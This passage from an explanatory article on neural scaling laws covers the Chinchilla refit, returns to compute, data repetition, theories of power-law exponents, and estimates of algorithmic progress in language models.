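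The Chinchilla study contained a mistake too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the study's lead authors later confirmed. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which contradicted the team's other methods. The new fit implies about 20 and raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method further and confirmed its guidance, so the advice to grow size and data together now looks secure, though the exact constants are much less certain.

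### What a hundred times more compute buys

If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, the loss depends on compute alone. Substituting the best *N* and *D* into the formula gives an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or 0.155, and the curve is roughly

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 · *C*^(−0.155).

The table gives the results, using the unrounded constants from the original fit. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, it also converts into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token:

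| Training compute | Excess loss | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.60 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.30 | 1.99 | 14% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.14 | 1.84 | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.69 | 18% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the excess loss, the part above the floor. Halving it twice therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute, but a developer could forecast both reductions before paying for that compute.

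The forecast gets less exact at larger amounts of compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the three losses are 2.31, 2.03 and 1.91. The two versions nearly agree at 10²¹ FLOP, where the original team had many experiments. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the excess loss left to remove is about a third smaller in the new version.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that these returns are very poor. He started from Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.050, or one twentieth. With that exponent, halving the loss requires doubling the compute twenty times, which multiplies it by about a million. Computer scientists would normally consider a method hopeless if the resources it needed grew as the twentieth power of the quality it delivered. Ord also pointed out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in most fields people would expect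 a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He added that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each improvement, but the next improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute used for the last. That fits what Baidu's researchers had found about network designs.

His calculation that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute is right for Kaplan's formula, which has no floor on the loss. But the answer depends heavily on which loss is halved. In a formula with a floor, halving the excess loss above it takes about 90 times the compute, which is a lot but far less than a million. Halving the total loss from 2.30 is impossible, because the result would be below the floor. Neither figure measures how much more useful the model will be to a buyer.

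A small fall in loss can matter a great deal because the loss is an average per token, and the effect multiplies over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.05, the model gives the correct token a probability about 5% higher on average, and the probability of a 100-token passage rises by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 150. A small fall in the average can also come from a large improvement on a few tokens. Most tokens in ordinary writing are either easy to predict or impossible to guess, and a model that learns to add correctly will improve its predictions only on the few tokens that give the answers to sums.

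For example, the formula puts the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher only about 0.05 apart, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. On a broader collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Some of the improvement may have other causes. The team also changed the training procedure slightly, and Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so the test questions were more likely to be in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this possible overlap as a concern for their text-prediction tests but considered it less serious for MMLU.

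Ord thinks scaling has worked because training had been so cheap that companies could multiply their spending thousands of times before the expense became a burden, and because the value of a better model may grow faster than its cost. So his argument is mainly a warning that if each visible improvement costs many times more than the last, the number of organisations that can pay for the next one will shrink quickly.

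### From loss to useful skill

Customers pay for working code and correct answers, and no formula converts loss directly into those. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure them more closely than loss does. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, because they can't rise above 100% or fall much below the score expected from guessing.

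Suppose that a model's ability *a* rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in compute, and that it solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.5(*a* − *d*))).

If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP solves half the problems in a benchmark, the scores look like this:

| Training compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 5% |
| 10²² FLOP | 18% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 50% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 82% |
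| 10²⁵ FLOP | 95% |

The model's ability improves steadily throughout, even though its score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points on coding tasks. This describes the middle of such a curve, and gains of that size can't continue for long on any one test.

How much the same networks appear to gain from more data can depend on how errors are counted. In the Baidu experiments, doubling the data cut the rate at which an image network's first guess was wrong by 19% (an exponent of 0.309) and the rate at which its five best guesses were all wrong by 29% (an exponent of 0.488).

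Epoch AI, the research group behind the Chinchilla refit, publishes a Capabilities Index that largely avoids the problem. The group uses a formula like the one above to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. When the best models all score close to 100% on an easy benchmark, harder ones still separate them, so the index has no fixed ceiling. The index rises close to linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

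Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Epoch AI had found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 scored above that trend.

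Companies both spent more on compute and improved their methods during those two years, so the yearly trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The points are also arbitrary units, so a rise from 160 to 174 may be worth much more to a customer than one from 146 to 160 if it takes a model from botching a day's work to finishing it. A straight line on this index is therefore compatible with both Ord's view of the costs and the companies' view of the benefits.

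### Running short of text

If data has to grow with the square root of compute, a developer may run out of good text before running out of money. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens already used Wikipedia 3.4 times over, though it used only 13% of the available code from GitHub.

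The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a correction for repeated text in 2023, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain and then challenge. Suppose there are *U* different tokens and the model sees them *R* more times after the first pass. The correction replaces *D* with an effective amount of data,

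*U* · (1 + *R** · (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R**))),

where *R** is a constant fitted to experiments. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less. However often the model rereads the text, the effective amount never exceeds *U* · (1 + *R**). Repetition eventually becomes useless on this account, but it never does harm.

In practice it can. A network that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its predictions for other text get worse, which is called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters, on between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens, with up to 16 passes. They compared the loss with what the Chinchilla formula would have given if all the text had been new. The gap grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was wider for larger models and smaller data sets. In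 its simplest form, their new formula adds a penalty of

*P* · *R* · *N*/*U*

to the Chinchilla loss, where *P* is another fitted constant.

This changes the advice for a developer who is short of text. In one test, the team had 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, and trained a model according to each formula. The original Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes through the data, the 2023 correction gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The new formula's model had the lowest loss, about 0.14 below that of the original formula's model, and did best on a set of 19 language tasks. Muennighoff's team had recommended smaller models and more passes, and Lovelace's team attributes the disagreement to a choice in the earlier analysis.

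Developers can also make repetition less harmful by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. Raising it to ten times its usual value cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

These experiments used far less unique data per parameter than frontier training does. The winning model in that test had more than four parameters per unique token. A model trained on 20 new tokens per parameter has only 0.05, and in the simple formula its penalty for each repeat is nearly 90 times smaller. A very large model should therefore lose little performance from two or three passes over good text, although nobody has checked the formula at that size.

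Whether text is running out depends on the kind of text. Lovelace and colleagues describe raw text as abundant and high-quality text as scarce, because developers now discard much of what they collect from the web and train repeatedly on the best of what remains. Text is scarcest for mathematics, computer code and languages with few speakers. A group building a model for one of those languages can run out of text even on a modest budget, and buying more compute will then help much less than the Chinchilla formula predicts.

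### How far ahead the formulas can see

The practical use of scaling laws is to forecast how a large model will perform by training small ones and fitting a curve to the results. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that these laws are local fits to experiments. A curve can fit many small models well and still be wrong about a large one. This happened with Kaplan's curve, although one of the team's own charts showed a sign of the problem. Porian and colleagues point out that, for many of the compute budgets in that chart, the best training run ended before the learning-rate warm-up did, or soon after.

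Hoffmann's team saw a similar warning in their own data. When they fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results, the lines had different slopes. This curvature, which their formula does not account for, suggested that even smaller models might be best at very large compute budgets.

*Skaling* (2026) presents a newer formula that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's and mostly predicts better than Chinchilla's. On one large set of training runs, it cut the error from 0.77 to 0.41 for models within the range used for fitting. The improvement was larger for forecasts that went beyond that range in only model size (from 1.48 to 0.47) or only data (from 1.98 to 0.88). For the models furthest outside the range, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32.

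The constants also depend on the data set. Kaplan's depend on how the text is cut into tokens, so two companies' models with the same loss of 2.0 may not be equally good. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on computer code, the exponent for model size rose from about 0.50 to 0.53. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that cleaner text favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter, a result cited by both Besiroglu's team and Pearce and Song. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may therefore be specific to DeepMind's web pages.

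Even a sound forecast can fail if the large run is not set up as well as the small ones. At Baidu, the networks trained on the most data had higher error than predicted, and the researchers closed much of the gap by adjusting the training settings. Finding the right settings at full size takes further expensive runs. Checking a forecast also requires expensive runs, which is why DeepMind, with more than 400 small models, had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare at the largest scale.

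## Why do the gains follow a power law?

Scaling laws come from fitting curves to experimental results, so the formulas don't explain why the curves have that shape. One simple explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and an enormous number of rare ones, and that networks learn the common ones first.

Suppose that the *k*-th most common pattern turns up in proportion to *k*^(−1.5). If the commonest pattern counts as 1, the tenth counts as about 0.03 and the hundredth as 0.001. Suppose also that a model goes wrong only on patterns it hasn't learned. Once it has learned the first *n*, its error is the sum of all the others:

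(*n* + 1)^(−1.5) + (*n* + 2)^(−1.5) + … ≈ 2/√*n*.

Going from 100 patterns to 10,000 therefore cuts the error tenfold. The amount of data has to grow even faster, because the model must wait longer to come across a rare pattern. If each example contains one pattern, and the model has to see a pattern ten times to learn it, the numbers are:

| Patterns learned | Error left | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
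| 100 | 0.2 | 26 thousand |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 26 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 26 billion |

Each tenfold cut in error takes a hundred times as many patterns and a thousand times as many examples, so the scaling exponent is 1/2 for patterns and 1/3 for examples.

Sorting has no such tail of rare cases, because one method covers every list. Spam does, which is why Graham found the last few percent so hard to catch. Someone who writes rules by hand has to notice each rare pattern, write a rule for it and check that the rule doesn't flag innocent mail. A training program handles the millionth pattern the same way as the first, so the developer can keep improving the model by paying for more data, parameters and compute.

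### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers, and that each piece is either learned or not. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common piece falls as *k*^(−(α + 1)), excess loss falls as *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of pieces learned. If every piece also takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent is α for parameters and α/(α + 1) for data. The example above has α = 0.5.

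They tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles that each asked whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, once they had enough parameters or data, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, although the researchers had built the power law into the data.

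In Pythia, a family of open language models, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump, so a typical token in real language probably depends on several skills. The simplest version of the theory also implies a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. The original Chinchilla fit roughly matches this. For the fit's parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory implies 0.25 for data, and the measured value was 0.28. Kaplan's exponents don't match, because the one for data (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters (0.076).

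Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for these sudden steps in realistic training. They recorded the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times. Their number fell over the course of training, roughly following a power law. The loss dropped early for common words, and late for computer code and tokens that depend on text much further back.

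When the team added up identical drops at the measured times, the total closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell. This held whether they varied training time, data or model size. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the times came from the same loss curves the team was trying to explain. In a more convincing experiment, they trained a small transformer on arithmetic puzzles, with equal numbers at each of ten levels of difficulty, and the loss fell in nearly a straight line with no clear power law.

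### Dividing a space into smaller regions

An older theory uses geometry. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat each input as a point in a space, and suppose that a network divides the space into small regions and fits a straight-line approximation in each one. If the regions become half as wide, the gap between a smooth curve and its straight-line approximation shrinks to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. But in a space of *d* dimensions, that takes 2^*d* times as many regions and so about 2^*d* times as many parameters. The loss therefore falls as

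*N*^(−4/*d*).

With eight dimensions, for example, a developer needs 256 times the parameters to cut the loss sixteenfold. Weather forecasters have the same problem in three dimensions when they shrink their grid boxes.

A photo may contain a million numbers, but a network that names the object in it can ignore most of the ways those numbers vary. The *d* in the formula counts only the variation that matters for the task. Researchers can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points inside a trained network. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents were close to 4/*d*. Small image classifiers also fitted this formula fairly well.

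Language models didn't match the 4/*d* prediction. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions and Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 implies only about 12, but the measured number was at least 90. The theory permits this, because the exponent can be larger than 4/*d* when a problem has helpful structure, but it means the theory can't predict the exponent for language.

The exponent doesn't always depend on the data. When you estimate a coin's bias from *D* tosses, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*D*, whatever the bias is. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) separate this kind of error, which comes from random variation, from the error that comes from dividing the space too coarsely. Only the second kind has an exponent that depends on the data.

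### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

A theory that attributes the power law to the data should be able to predict the exponent from measurements of the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. With *n* tokens of context, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks as *n*^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens *n* places apart, it falls as *n*^(−β). This β is different from the one in the Chinchilla formula.

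A model trained on *P* tokens can't detect every correlation, because chance alone produces false ones with a strength of about 1/√*P*. A real correlation stands out only if *n*^(−β) is larger than that, so the model can use about *P*^(1/(2β)) tokens of context. Putting this distance into the first formula shows that the excess loss should fall as

*P*^(−γ/(2β)).

The team tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the data should let the model use about 1.5 times as much context and remove 12% of the excess loss. For WikiText, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured learning curves, and the team had not adjusted any constants to fit them.

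This is the best evidence that the data determines the exponent, but the models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas frontier models work with more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate γ from trained models, though different kinds of model gave nearly the same value. And the argument assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of whatever context it can detect. They expect shallow networks to fail at this, and they leave open the possibility that some undiscovered design would do better than the formula predicts.

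### Power laws without a power law in the data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the training data does. They joined 8,192 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving randomly from point to point along the links. When they trained small transformers to predict the next point, the excess loss fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted the results much worse.

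The same team then trained transformers on simpler and simpler imitations of English, ending with text in which each token depended only on the one before. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't, but the complexity of the data can still affect how steeply the loss falls.

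Crowding inside the network could be one cause. Researchers treat a token's embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, as a direction in space. The length of the list is the model's width. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, only 1,000 directions can be at right angles to each other, but the model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens. It therefore uses directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition, and each overlap makes the model slightly more likely to confuse one thing with another. When many directions share a space of width *m*, the typical squared overlap is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the part of the loss that comes from overlap.

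Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a small network trained to compress and recover 10,240 features. When they discouraged overlap, the network left out the rare features. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as Michaud's theory implies. When they encouraged overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the network's width, for a wide range of frequencies. In four families of open language models, the measured exponent for width was 0.91, close to the predicted 1.

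Another possible source is softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. To become more certain, the model has to move the scores further apart. Let *s* be the overall size of the scores. As *s* grows, most of the remaining loss comes from cases where the top tokens have nearly equal scores. The share of such cases shrinks as 1/*s*, and so does the loss. Training increases *s* at a rate given by the slope of the loss, which is about 1/*s*². So *s* grows as the cube root of training time *t*, and the loss falls as *t*^(−1/3). This argument, from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), doesn't depend on how often words occur, only on the right answers being fairly certain. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports the same exponent when the softmax is in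 the middle of a small network.

### Are the exponents fixed?

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines these mechanisms into the hypothesis that today's language models all share the same exponents, and that changes to the data or the design affect only the coefficients, the constants that multiply each term. The proposed exponents are 1/3 for data, 1 for width and 1 for the number of layers. In a well-proportioned network, the last two combine to give 1/3 for parameters. With the best split between parameters and data, the exponent for compute is 1/6, so halving the excess loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. The original Chinchilla fit gives about 90 times.

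Their formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four of the Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. The exponent for data was below 1/3 in the original Chinchilla fit, at 0.28, and above it in the corrected one, at 0.37.

These matches don't rule out the theories based on data. The example at the start of this section also has a data exponent of exactly 1/3, and it depends only on how often patterns occur. A fixed exponent is also hard to reconcile with Baidu's measurements, which ranged from 0.066 to 0.309 depending on the task, or with the values of 0.141 and 0.185 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and confirmed. Liu and Gore suggest that the data may determine the exponent early in training, while the model's predictions are still vague, and that softmax determines it later.

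Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers fit the curves. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can depend on how people prepare the data, and that the power-law formula may partly reflect the few kinds of curve that researchers try.

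Changing the optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each parameter, doesn't seem to change the exponent for data. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) compared seven optimisers on a single-layer network. The loss fell at different speeds with different optimisers, but with the best settings for each amount of data, the exponent for the final loss was close to 1/3 for all seven. A better optimiser could still lower the loss by a constant factor.

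The design of the network may change the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites experiments on networks that predict the forces between atoms. The exponents for parameters, data and compute changed when the networks had a built-in rule that rotating a molecule also rotates its forces. In language, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with compute.

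The most direct challenge comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They start with a shallower transformer and, at least halfway through training, copy its middle layers to make it deeper. They also rescale the signal between blocks of layers and add back the output of an early block. A standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰ FLOP. The advantage would have stayed about the same if only the coefficients had changed.

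To check the forecast, the team trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget they had used for the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. By their curves, the advantage is 1.8 times at that budget and 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. However, the first figure relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer, and the second is for about 8,000 times the compute of their largest run.

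Poor tuning can hide an effect like this. When Chen and colleagues added only the change between blocks and kept the standard transformer's training settings, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Earlier researchers who found that new designs only shifted the curve may have missed some differences in slope.

Even so, the improvement is small. If an advantage grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, the exponent is about 4% larger. If halving the excess loss used to take 90 times the compute, it would now take about 75 times.

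Choosing the data differently might do more. In the example at the start, a developer who could find equal numbers of examples of every pattern the model needed would raise the data exponent from 1/3 to 1/2. Halving the error would then take four times the data instead of eight. But rare patterns are hard to find. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by giving a model more of the text it was just about ready to learn from, and its loss on new text fell 11% faster. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite work from 2022 in which selecting data carefully gave faster gains than a power law.

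### What a steeper curve would change

If the exponents are fixed, Ord is right that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each improvement but don't change how quickly that requirement grows. With a compute exponent of 1/6, the next halving of the excess loss still takes 64 times as much compute as the last. Developers who want the best model will keep needing very large budgets, even with better algorithms.

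A discovery that doubled the exponent to 1/3 would reduce that factor of 64 to 8. A small developer who found such a method and kept it secret might overtake much richer rivals. If everyone had the method, any given level of performance would eventually take far less compute to reach, but having more compute than a rival would also give a bigger lead. A developer with 100 times as much compute as a rival gets an excess loss about 2.2 times lower when the exponent is 1/6, and would get one about 4.6 times lower if it were 1/3.

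## How much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms, and who gains from them?

Better algorithms have greatly reduced the compute needed to train a neural network to a given level of performance. Estimates of the reduction range from under tenfold to many thousandfold, partly because some improvements save far more compute in large models than in small ones. If most improvements work this way, the developers with the most compute gain the most from new ideas, even when those ideas are public.

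Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old method takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one takes 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. The developer can reach the same loss with a third of the compute, or use the original amount and match what the old method would have achieved with three times as much.

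A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every size. In this made-up example, method A always halves the compute, while method B saves more as the target gets harder:

| Target loss | Old method | Method A | Gain from A | Method B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| 2.5 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 2.2 | 10²² FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50 |

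Someone who tried both methods only on the easiest target would think they were equally good. Researchers call an improvement like B scale-dependent. Merge sort is also scale-dependent, since its advantage over the obvious way of sorting grows with the length of the list.

### Early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an influential early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photos. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could match this with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photos and half as much calculation per pass. Over the same seven years,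 Moore's law (chips doubling in power about every two years) would have given an 11-fold improvement.

The figure of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. The choice of target accuracy can matter much more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a network's first guess to be right 60% of the time halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks.

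Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that parameters and data become more useful every year. A model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens, published *t* years after the starting date, counts as if it had

*N* · *e*^(*at*) parameters and *D* · *e*^(*bt*) tokens,

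where *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement. In their best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Continued from 2014 to 2023, that trend gives a total gain of about 22,000. Developers increased the compute they used about a million-fold over the same period, so extra compute still contributed more than better algorithms.

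Ho and colleagues did not observe the 22,000-fold gain directly. They point out that they never saw even a 10,000-fold saving between two models, and that their result is not evidence that tiny models can now match much larger ones. Their formula also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious objection. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some are ahead, and they decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. A developer with excellent algorithms may stop at a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat its rivals. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the formula attributes the difference to the passage of time. The fit by Ho and colleagues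 has a data exponent of about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. Whitfill's first rough estimate from this gap was that progress had been overstated by a factor of about nine.

The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, so its effect compounds. Dividing the rate by nine would shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. That is hard to believe, because Hernandez and Brown found that after only three years the transformer matched an older translation system with 61 times less compute. Whitfill also shows that the error could go the other way if the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data. In simulations with a true improvement of 45% a year, the method's estimate could be 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether those developers had the most data.

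Anson Ho has since called this a potentially devastating objection to the 2024 estimate. Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists estimates with error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho guesses about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports very wide ranges, and its data covered too few sizes to check whether the gains depended on scale.

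### Taking the improvements apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT avoided some of these problems by running experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to find out where a 22,000-fold gain could have come from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the changed model needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

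| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent each token's position in the text | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

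The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

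The same thing happened within the transformer family. Restoring the 2017 versions of four parts should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform even worse than in the Model T. People have tuned the rest of a modern network to suit its current parts, so removing one part exaggerates its contribution. This is a problem for anyone who adds up published improvements, because inventors usually test their improvements one at a time.

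Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to only about 76, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

Scale-dependent improvements could account for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text and subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9. The LSTM's scaling exponent for compute was 0.067 and the transformer's was 0.093. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by nearly 2.5. The 2017 version of the transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so later changes to its parts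 hardly affected the exponent.

The gain from switching from Kaplan's approach to Chinchilla's also depended on scale, although the switch required no new kind of network. The two approaches perform about equally well within the range of Kaplan's experiments, but for larger models Kaplan's wastes more and more compute by training on too little text. The team calculated the models' loss from the Chinchilla formula rather than measuring it.

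Continuing all these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team treats as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 3,360 |

Since the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years.

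The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The transformers had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and they were poor models. A loss of 5.3 means they typically gave the right token a probability of 0.5%. The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 100,000 times what the largest LSTM used. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000. The team used a single kind of LSTM with one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size they tried, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time doing the same for LSTMs. More of that work might narrow the gap.

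Two other pieces of evidence support the general picture. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used figures from the original transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain over earlier translation systems, at compute budgets thousands of times larger than those at which Gundlach's team measured a 7.9-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts also grew with compute. The studies disagree about the size of that gain, with one finding 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but both figures are well above the constant 2-fold gain that Gundlach's team assumed.

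If the gains depend on scale, a claim such as "algorithms improve threefold every year" needs a baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but invent nothing. Their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, over which the team assumes a constant twofold gain.

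### What 809 released models show

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025, using estimates of training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They fitted a formula that splits each score into four parts: the effect of compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own advantage, and factors specific to the model.

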